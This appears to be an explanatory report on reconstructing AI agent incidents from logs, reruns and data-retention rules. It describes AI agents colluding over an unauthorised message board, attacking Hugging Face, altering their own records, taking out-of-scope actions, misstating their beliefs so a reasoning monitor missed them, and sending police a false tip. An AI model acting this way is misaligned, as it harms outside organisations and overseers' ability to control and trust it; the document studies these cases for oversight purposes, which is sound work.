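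A company can also test agents without any recorded results. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank tests support agents with made-up customers and made-up tool results. The simulator has to keep these consistent, so that a card's status does not change between two lookups. Simulated and real failure scores correlated strongly, but across only four versions of one agent. Nubank's researchers say that the simulation does not test the bank's actual systems, and the bank uses the results only to choose which versions to try on real customers. That is sensible because the live trial can correct the simulation's mistakes. An auditor who wants to know what an agent could have done to a particular payment system in March has no such trial.

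### Limits for capability testing

Reruns can test whether an earlier agent would have acted the same way at the same point in a conversation, which an ordinary test can't. The auditor could take the September conversations in which the agent split a refund, cut each one just before the refund, and have the restored March agent write what comes next. If the March agent splits refunds too, the cause probably predates the summer. If it never does so in dozens of attempts, the auditor can start swapping in later notes and tools. However, the conversations still contain the September agent's messages from before the cut. If that agent had already offered the customer three credits, the March agent may just go along with the offer.

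The published results are better evidence of how models behave than of what they can do. Williams and colleagues measured how often a model misbehaves in normal use, and hardly anyone asks ChatGPT to do the hardest thing it can do. A model could go through 700,000 ordinary conversations without showing that it can break into a bank's computers. To find the limit of an ability, a tester has to set tasks near that limit and give the model good tools and many attempts.

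The method misses rare events for the same reason. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10 percent chance of including a case. Sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling could help, but only if old conversations contain the situations that trigger the failure.

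The rerun also covers only one reply. In an agent session, that reply can include many tool calls, but everything before it comes from the older model's session. The rerun can't show whether the new model would have reached that point, or what the customer would have said next. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement, but they were estimating misbehavior rates in chat, so the result may not apply to a job that takes an agent 40 turns to finish.

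Williams and colleagues excluded much of OpenAI's traffic from the chat study: business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, and all API traffic. The retailer's agent calls its model through an API, so the study contains no agents like it. The coding experiment covers only OpenAI staff, who use Codex more heavily and with different permissions than most customers.

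Models seldom recognize these reruns as tests, which is an advantage over ordinary tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labeled 5.12 percent of the reruns as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations and at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each ordinary test. A restored agent that recognizes an audit might handle refunds more carefully than it did in March.

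For categories such as lying about tools, OpenAI's graders read the model's private reasoning, which companies that rent a model usually can't see. Outsiders also lack recent conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. WildChat contains chats rather than agent sessions, so it has no tool results to replay.

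## Reconstructing the July 2026 Hugging Face incident from saved records

To rerun its recorded conversations, OpenAI needed both the records and a model to continue them. The outside investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had the records of the attack but could not run the model behind most of it.

The break-in began during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 of them communicated without permission through a message board they had set up on an internal server. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

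### Three visits to OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from transcripts and a copy of the message board. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke to nine of its researchers, and received unredacted transcripts, each containing one agent's reasoning, actions and tool results. OpenAI set the period they would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published report.

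OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice as the gaps in their data became clear.

| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the message board | What the data allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | A partial account, since the transcripts held only about 30 percent of the agents' activity |
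| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A nearly complete account |

OpenAI had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. They were useful for studying the attack, but investigators could not use them to count the agents that had not taken part. For the last visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main board, which let Wijk and colleagues establish that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack had taken part.

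The fuller set also showed that "PHASEONE", a word all over the messages, was the name of an agent that had been handing out work to hundreds of others. The investigators had thought it was a stage of some project.

### Rebuilding times and messages

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those quickly enough. Agents sometimes saw the time themselves, for instance after running a command that prints the date. Wijk and colleagues used these moments as fixed points and spaced the entries between them evenly. If an agent saw the time $t_a$ at entry $a$ of its transcript and $t_b$ at entry $b$, the estimate for an entry $i$ in between is

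$$\hat{t}_i = t_a + \frac{i-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a).$$

They tested this by hiding one known time and estimating it from its neighbors, about 139,000 times. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. Known times come in clusters, so the test provides little evidence about accuracy in long stretches without any.

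In one case an agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. An investigator would need more accurate times than these estimates to find out whether anyone had read the proposal in time, because about one estimate in ten was off by a minute or more. OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions to check the method. Saving a timestamp would have taken eight bytes per action.

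The message board also had to be rebuilt, because most of its 1.2 million entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files and could decode 4,489 of them. About 63,000 other entries were ordinary messages, many of which were hard to understand without knowing what the writer was working on.

The board also didn't record who read each message, just as the version history in Managed Agents lists changes to notes but not reads. The investigators therefore went back to the transcripts, had GPT-5.6 Sol pick out the most important messages that each agent wrote and read, and then matched readers to writers. The resulting collection has about 110,000 messages, more than the board ever held, partly because it includes messages that agents tried and failed to post.

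### What was missing

An investigator can check for missing records by trying to trace known messages back to the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for the moment when somebody wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely writer, but not the action, for six more. They could not identify a writer for the remaining message.

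From this they concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain just over 90 percent of it. A sample of 100 barely supports the higher figure, because one miss in 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 5 percent. Still, any company could run this test on its own logs if it has two records of the same events.

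Each time the system reset an agent's container, it erased the latest part of that agent's transcript. These resets removed the record of about 3 to 4 percent of the activity. Other transcripts stop early for unknown reasons. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that an outside process shut them down. A log from the system that launched and stopped the agents might have shown the cause immediately.

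OpenAI had also destroyed some evidence while fixing an earlier problem. Agents had left each other messages on the same server in June, and the messages were erased when the company replaced the server with a fresh copy on 6 July. Wijk and colleagues saw one transcript from before that date and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing. Copying the old server's files before the switch would have preserved the messages.

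### Reading the logs with AI agents

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran twelve searches over the whole set, each for one kind of behavior, such as attacking Hugging Face or deleting messages. For each relevant entry, the model wrote an explanation and rated the entry's importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the top-rated entries and a random selection, and the investigators checked some of the results by hand. The search for agents that tried to warn a human found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

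This took about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. Over the three visits, the company also raised the investigators' rate limit for its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A company that promises outsiders access to its logs would have to offer similar support, or the outsiders could read only a small fraction of the logs.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that one analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and that another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them, though they found no instance of this.

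### Records that an agent cannot reach

In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, the agents had altered parts of the record. The alterations they found were small, but anyone who relies on a log needs to know that the agent could not have changed it. A program outside the agent's sandbox should therefore write the record, as in Vispute and Kadam's design, and immediately send it to storage the agent can't access. This also prevents a container reset from wiping it.

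Readers also need a way to check that nobody has changed the record since. A chain of hashes does this. Let $r_i$ be the $i$-th entry in the log, $H$ a hash function, and $\|$ the joining of two pieces of data. Each entry gets the hash

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i).$$

If somebody edits the fifth entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The company can give the newest hash to an outside party every hour, which adds up to about 280 KB a year. An investigator who later receives the log recomputes the chain and compares it with the hashes the outside party holds. The outside party learns nothing about the log's contents, because nobody can practically work back from a hash to the text.

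OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign to the contrary. Hashes deposited in July would have let them check this claim. But hashes can't be used to detect an entry that was false when the program wrote it, or the deletion of entries added after the last deposited hash.

A second record kept by somebody else helps detect false entries. Hugging Face did its own forensic analysis and counted about 17,600 automated actions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The retailer's payment system is a similar second record, since it records each credit regardless of what the support agent's log contains.

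### Questions that needed the model

The logs were enough to establish which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they divided the work, and what reasons they gave. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, often because they wanted to help the other agents.

According to The Decoder, METR had earlier asked, in addition to logs, to run every model involved, reproduce the behavior in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data. The investigators got the interviews but could not query the research model. OpenAI told them it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and that its own researchers could not use the model either. Wijk and colleagues therefore worked from saved records, without restoring the agents that led the attack.

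The weights were encrypted, so they presumably still exist. Locking them away is a sensible precaution with a model that broke into another company's systems, but it leaves open whether the same agents would have done something worse given the chance, and whether one of them could have managed the attack alone with enough time. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have, but say this is hard to judge without further experiments.

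The logs also aren't enough to estimate how likely another such attack is. The 700 agents read the same messages and encouraged one another, so their decisions weren't independent, and the attack is statistically closer to one event than to 700. OpenAI's researchers told the investigators that these models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May, so that part of the behavior recurs. But the investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

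Repeating the whole incident would require the shared server, thousands of agents and their timing, which nobody saved together. Rerunning a single agent from a point in its transcript is much easier, and Anthropic did this with its own incidents.

### Anthropic's reruns from saved transcripts

On 9 September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic still had both the models and the transcripts. Much as OpenAI did with its coding sessions, the researchers cut a transcript at a chosen action and let the model continue with simulated tools. They repeated this many times, sometimes after editing what the model had just seen.

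In one incident, an internal research model broke into outside accounts, concluded that they were real, and stopped. On most reruns it continued the attack, so Anthropic thinks the original outcome may have been luck, which the log alone would not have shown.

Reruns also changed the company's view of why its models had attacked. In July it had reported, based on repeated statements in their reasoning, that the models seemed to believe the real internet was part of a simulation. The researchers then took the tool results from the incident involving one model, Claude Mythos 5, and showed them one at a time to separate copies of it. The copies judged that 79 percent probably came from real systems, while Mythos 5 had clearly labeled about 1 percent that way during the incident. Adding evidence that the systems were real made the model mention the possibility more often but hardly changed its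 actions. It abandoned its original route only when told outright that the machine was on the public internet. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased toward continuing, and regrets relying on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

A log contains the reasons an agent gave for its actions, which may not be the real ones. Accounts of the agents' motives in the Hugging Face incident rely on the same kind of text, so readers should treat them with caution.

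Mythos 5's run lasted 1,881 actions, and the scaffold twice condensed the earlier transcript to make room. Researchers paused the transcript and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Before the second condensation, the model acknowledged this in almost none of its answers, but just after it, the model did so in about 40 percent. A tester who restarts such an agent needs the condensed text the model saw, because the full history would put it in a different state.

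As in OpenAI's reruns, what came before the cut also influences the model, so the choice of cutting point can change the result a good deal. When the researchers inserted a reminder of the permitted targets, Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent if it had taken three turns since reading it.

Repeating the whole run from the start avoids this. It also gives an estimate of how often a behavior occurs, while a single transcript can show only that the behavior is possible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent, with a margin of error from about 11 to 35 percent.

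Some questions about safeguards can be answered without rerunning the agent, because a monitor takes the log as its input. Anthropic ran its monitors on the incident transcripts and found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

### Searching old transcripts

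According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to discover that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Some of Anthropic's cases took months to discover.

Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which the company thought Claude might have had internet access. The agent found three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. It missed a group of transcripts in which Claude also had access, which staff noticed in August while collecting files for METR. Those transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

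Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, for signs of internet access such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes further cases in which models submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around access restrictions, or used a software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic considers these much milder than the earlier incidents and says they had minimal impact.

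In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder while practicing tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police then found the tip in their own records, marked as spam.

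The large summer search may have missed such cases because it was looking for break-ins, and a completed web form does not resemble one. Companies often learn what to look for only after an incident, so old transcripts can become useful long after the tests that produced them. If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 60 days, it could not have found the tip on 28 September.

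## How long records are kept: provider defaults, court orders and law

Anthropic still had its test logs 72 days after Claude sent the false police tip. Providers usually delete the text of customers' API calls sooner, and many customers pay for or negotiate even faster deletion.

### What an investigator would want

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) set out which records an investigator would need to work out why an agent caused harm. They borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, and look for causes in how the developer built the agent, the situation it was working in, and its own errors, such as overlooking an instruction. If the support agent split a refund, its prompt would show which rules it had been given, the payment system's replies would show whether a single payment had failed, and its reasoning might show whether it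 had noticed the approval limit.

| Category | What developers and deployers should keep | Who has it in the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | All inputs and outputs of each model and each part of the scaffold, the model's reasoning, times and identifiers | The retailer, except for reasoning that Anthropic does not pass on |
| System documentation and access | Training and test methods, a change log for each version, settings such as temperature and seed, and a way to give investigators access | Anthropic for the model, the retailer for its scaffold |
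| Tool information | Each call and result, errors, access rights, and the tool's state before, during and after use | The retailer and the payment company |

According to Ezell and colleagues, the system's configuration (its version, temperature and random seeds) and access to the model and system are useful mainly for reconstructing an incident. They add that reconstruction also requires the complete inputs to the model. Most of the other records, like the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, help explain what happened but would not let anyone run the agent again.

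For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have access to the same model version and runtime environment, for example on the developer's premises. Their list does not separately mention old weights or a copy of the agent's memory store, although "system artifacts" could cover both.

Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders still can't tell exactly why Copilot obeyed. The researchers would want to see the email, the prompts built from it, the model's reasoning, and a change log of the defenses before and after the repair. A tester would also need the unrepaired version to check how much the repair helped.

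Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if somebody needs to investigate. They suggest longer periods from the start for agents that do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or buying things from a user's account. A support agent that issues refunds probably belongs in that group. Ezell and colleagues consider Anthropic's 30 days a good model for the default period. That is reasonable for incidents that somebody notices quickly, but too short for an auditor who asks in September about events in March.

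### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep

When a customer calls a model through an API, the provider may keep the text to look for abuse or because a feature needs it later. How long the provider keeps it depends on the feature, so two agents running on the same model can leave very different records.

| What the agent leaves with the provider | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Text of ordinary calls | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; the Responses API also stores responses for at least 30 days by default | Deleted within 30 days |
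| Text flagged as a possible violation | Longer if reasonably necessary to protect OpenAI's services or other people | Up to 2 years; the classifiers' scores up to 7 years |
| Sessions of hosted agents | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they expire | Until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Files in a hosted code sandbox | Until the sandbox expires or the customer deletes it | Up to 30 days |

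The OpenAI column comes from OpenAI's developer documentation. By default, an agent can use a saved response ID to return to a conversation for 30 days. If the agent stores the conversation through the separate Conversations feature, it remains available until somebody deletes it.

Anthropic has published two different accounts of how long it keeps API data by default. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that the company deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days. *API and data retention*, in the developer documentation, says that it keeps no conversation content by default, except for certain powerful models. In March the retailer's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, which is not one of those models, so Anthropic may have kept its conversations for up to 30 days or not at all. An auditor should assume that they were not kept.

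Google keeps prompts, added context and responses from its Gemini API for 55 days, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. Google Cloud, its service for businesses, could keep abuse logs for up to 30 days under its September 2025 policy, and customers could ask to opt out of the logging.

The companies chose these periods to catch misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of somebody who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Each request may look harmless alone, so the provider can see the pattern only if it still has the others. A month of records is enough for that, but finding out whether a model already had some ability six months ago takes a longer record, and often a different kind.

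### Contracts under which the provider keeps nothing

Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers after returning them. Banks, hospitals and law firms want these because they have promised their own clients confidentiality. OpenAI and Anthropic require approval for these agreements. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that customers there have to take several separate steps.

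The name is a little misleading, because the agreements don't cover features that need storage to work. OpenAI keeps data from hosted agents, conversations and files even when the customer has an agreement. Anthropic excludes Managed Agents unless the customer hosts the agent. It does not block customers from using excluded features, so a developer at the retailer could turn on a file feature and start leaving records with Anthropic, perhaps without knowing it. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these agreements.

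A zero-retention agreement limits only the provider, so the customer can still keep its own records. The retailer builds the prompts, receives the answers and runs the refund tool, so it can log all of this. Ezell and colleagues warn that a full investigation may be impossible under such an agreement, which is too pessimistic if the customer keeps these logs. The retailer cannot log what it never receives, such as the model's full private reasoning or text that the provider adds to the prompt. That material might exist for 30 days without an agreement, but with one it is gone as soon as the model has answered.

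Providers have started to limit zero-retention agreements for their strongest models. Anthropic requires at least 30 days' retention for what it calls Covered Models. The list began with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and now includes Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Eligible customers can still get zero retention on the Fable models for a limited time. Otherwise, records from the models most likely to need re-examination are now kept for at least 30 days.

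### An agent whose records are in two places

Suppose the retailer saved its own logs in March, while Anthropic and the payment company each held some of the agent's state. On 1 April, the retailer could have put together almost everything about 1 March. By September, Anthropic's copy of the calls would have expired, and so would the 30-day guarantee on old versions of notes. The payment company would follow its own retention rules. Anthropic's promise to keep old models covers only the weights.

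If each of several holders deletes its part after a different period, the complete record lasts only as long as the shortest one. With retention periods $R_1, \dots, R_n$, an investigator who needs every part has

$$R = \min(R_1, \dots, R_n)$$

days to ask for it. A retailer that keeps its logs for seven years gains little for an exact reconstruction if a provider's part lasts 30 days. It has to copy that part across within the 30 days, or do without it.

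Finding out which company holds a record can also take time. In July 2026, Google Cloud told customers who used Claude Fable 5 on its service that they had to let it share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. By November, Anthropic's documentation described the retained data as staying with Google. An auditor with 30 days to find a record could lose much of that time by writing to the wrong company.

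### The order to stop deleting ChatGPT logs

A 2025 court order required OpenAI to suspend its rules for deleting chats. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles, and other news organizations followed. Among other things, they argued that people used ChatGPT to read articles without paying, and they wanted the chat logs as evidence. Before the order, OpenAI deleted chats within 30 days of a user's request.

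In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the deleted chats. On 13 May, after receiving no answer that satisfied her, she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025). The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

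According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the court's preservation order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. Nor did it affect customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no data of theirs to preserve.

Wang's concern was bias. People who use ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be more likely to delete the chat afterwards, so the chats that remained would make the practice look rarer than it was. Let $d$ be the share of chats that users delete, and let $p_k$ and $p_d$ be the rates of some behavior among the kept and the deleted chats. The true rate is

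$$p = (1-d)\,p_k + d\,p_d.$$

If users delete 10 percent of chats, and the behavior occurs in 1 percent of the kept chats and 3 percent of the deleted ones, the true rate is 1.2 percent. Even a large sample of kept chats will give 1 percent. The auditor could have the same problem, because a customer who talked the support agent into improper credits would have good reason to ask the retailer to delete the conversation.

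### OpenAI's objections

In its objection of 3 June, OpenAI (2025) argued that the order made it break its word to hundreds of millions of users, who tell ChatGPT about their health, money and relationships. It also called the order useless. It already had tens of billions of chats that users had not deleted, and everyone agreed that the only practical way to study them was to take a sample. By OpenAI's reading, the news organizations had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994 percent of the data they wanted kept had nothing to do with their claims. (The remainder could still be 1.2 million chats in every 20 billion.)

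OpenAI also objected to the cost and estimated that the work would take months of engineering time. In an earlier filing, it told the court that compliance was "not a switch-flip". That is believable for a system built to delete data on schedule, and it is a reason to build in a way to pause deletion before anyone needs it. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, a law firm commentary by Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, advises companies to design systems that can pause deletion for one user, region or product.

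The strongest objection concerned the API. All API logs expired after 30 days, so customers could not delete particular logs to hide what they had done, and the news organizations' theory did not apply. This seems right as a point about sampling, since deletion by age does not favor one sort of conversation over another. But it does remove every conversation from a particular day, and the auditor's question is about particular days in March.

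District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's challenge on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

### How the order ended

In October, the two sides agreed to end OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted logs. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) set the end date at 26 September, 136 days after the duty began. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving the logs of accounts linked to a list of websites that the news organizations had named, wherever the users were.

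The saved chats could not be used for safety research, because OpenAI kept them in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations. They also consisted of prompts and answers, which would have helped to replay a conversation, as OpenAI does with its reruns, but not to restore an agent with its files and tools.

The dispute over logs continued after the order ended. In March 2026, Wang told OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it had installed a filter against repeating protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July, the news organizations asked for sanctions, and their lawyer accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI had earlier told the court in a sworn statement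 that the lawsuit had not led it to delete any data. A company that deletes logs on a schedule can struggle to prove later that it had no other reason for deleting them.

### Keeping evidence without keeping everyone's secrets

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people ask a company to erase their personal data and bars companies from keeping it longer than they need it. There are exceptions, including for legal claims and for duties under EU or national law. A retailer that keeps six months of complaints in case someone wants to retest its agent has a much weaker reason than either of those. The retailer can reduce the conflict with the GDPR in several ways, but each one loses some evidence or adds work.

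Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies redact names and other details from the incident reports they send out, but keep a fuller log for investigators. As with OpenAI's reruns, an agent may behave differently on redacted text.

Separating the data, as OpenAI did, restricts who can see the text but leaves it intact. Anthropic also restricts access to the text it keeps for Covered Models. Its staff cannot read the text by default, but a few approved reviewers can when a classifier flags something, and a log they cannot alter records each access. These restrictions protect users from curious employees, but the companies still keep text that users have asked them to delete.

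OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system in August that keeps prompts and answers either in the customer's own storage or encrypted in OpenAI's storage with a key that only the customer has. Automated programs look for misuse across many related requests and send OpenAI the type and severity of a problem, without the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar arrangement on 1 September, after Anthropic had worked on it with more than 100 customers. Its alerts go to the customer's own staff.

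These systems exist to detect misuse, but they could also help auditors because the text is stored in an account the customer controls. The provider's program may need only recent text. The customer, who pays for storage, decides whether to keep older text.

The retailer could also encrypt each shopper's records with a separate key. To honor a deletion request, it would destroy that shopper's key, making every copy of the records unreadable, including those in old backups. If it computes its chain of hashes over the encrypted entries, an investigator can still check that nobody has altered the rest of the log. But destroying the key does not erase lessons that the agent drew from the conversation and stored in its own notes, or that a developer trained into the model's weights.

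The cheapest remedy would be for the retailer to delete everything after 30 days unless something suspicious happened, in which case it would save the agent's notes, prompt, code and recent conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep text for longer when their classifiers flag it.

A trigger catches only the problems it was written to detect. A provider's misuse classifier is unlikely to flag a $90 credit, so the retailer would need its own rule, such as one that flags several credits to one customer within a day that together exceed the approval limit. The rule also has to fire before the records are deleted. If a company takes $D$ days to notice a problem and keeps its records for $R$ days, the records survive only when $D \le R$. For the police tip, $D = 72$, so records kept for OpenAI's 30 days or Google's 55 would already have been deleted.

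Saved suspicious cases are also a poor guide to how often something happens, because they exclude the ordinary ones. The retailer could fix this by also keeping a random 1 percent of conversations. If its agent handles 10,000 a day, it would save 36,500 a year, and a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 conversations should turn up about 36 times in that sample. About 99 percent of conversations would still be deleted on time.

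### What the law requires companies to keep

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules on logs, but they cover only uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Handling refunds is not on the list. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they run. Articles 19 and 26 require both the company that provides the system and the one that uses it to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must also keep its technical documentation, including dated and signed test reports, for ten years.

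Even if the rules applied to the retailer, six months would be slightly too short for the auditor, because the retailer could delete its 1 March log on 1 September, before the audit on 20 September. The Act also does not require logs to include complete prompts and tool results, so a company could have lawful logs that are too incomplete to replay.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

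Article 73, on serious incidents, comes closest in the Act to protecting the system itself. Until a provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter a high-risk system in a way that could affect later investigation of the incident's causes. This would stop a company from hastily replacing a faulty agent and losing the old one, but it does not cover a version that the company replaced before anyone noticed a problem.

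Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has separately required companies that develop general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to keep up-to-date documentation of each model, including how they tested it and what they found. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, but the Act does not require the developer to keep a model it has retired.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. For the most capable models, signatories keep records of their evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after release, and records of serious incidents for at least five. They also give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples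 help a reader understand what a test involved but are too few to recompute its success rate. Ezell and colleagues noted that a draft of the code asked for the chain of events behind an incident only "as far as it is reconstructable". Under that wording, a developer that kept few records could report little about an incident.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A developer that redacts part of a published document must keep the full version for five years. The law does not require developers to keep users' logs, raw test results or old models.

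New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, came closer to what a later tester needs. It would have required large developers to keep records of their tests and results while a model was in use and for five years afterward, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that it be amended, and the amended act follows California's model and drops this requirement. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

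| Rule | Applies | Test records | Logs of use | The system itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Ten years | At least six months | No, apart from the limit on changes after an incident |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | Yes, as part of the model's documentation | No | No |
| EU code of practice | To companies that sign | At least ten years | Only records of serious incidents, for at least five years | No |
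| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Only the full text of redacted documents, for five years | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | From January 2027 | As in California | No | No |

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, and the developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If Anthropic wrote its promise to keep old weights into its framework, California could enforce the promise, at least until the company revised the document, which it may do if it publishes its reasons.
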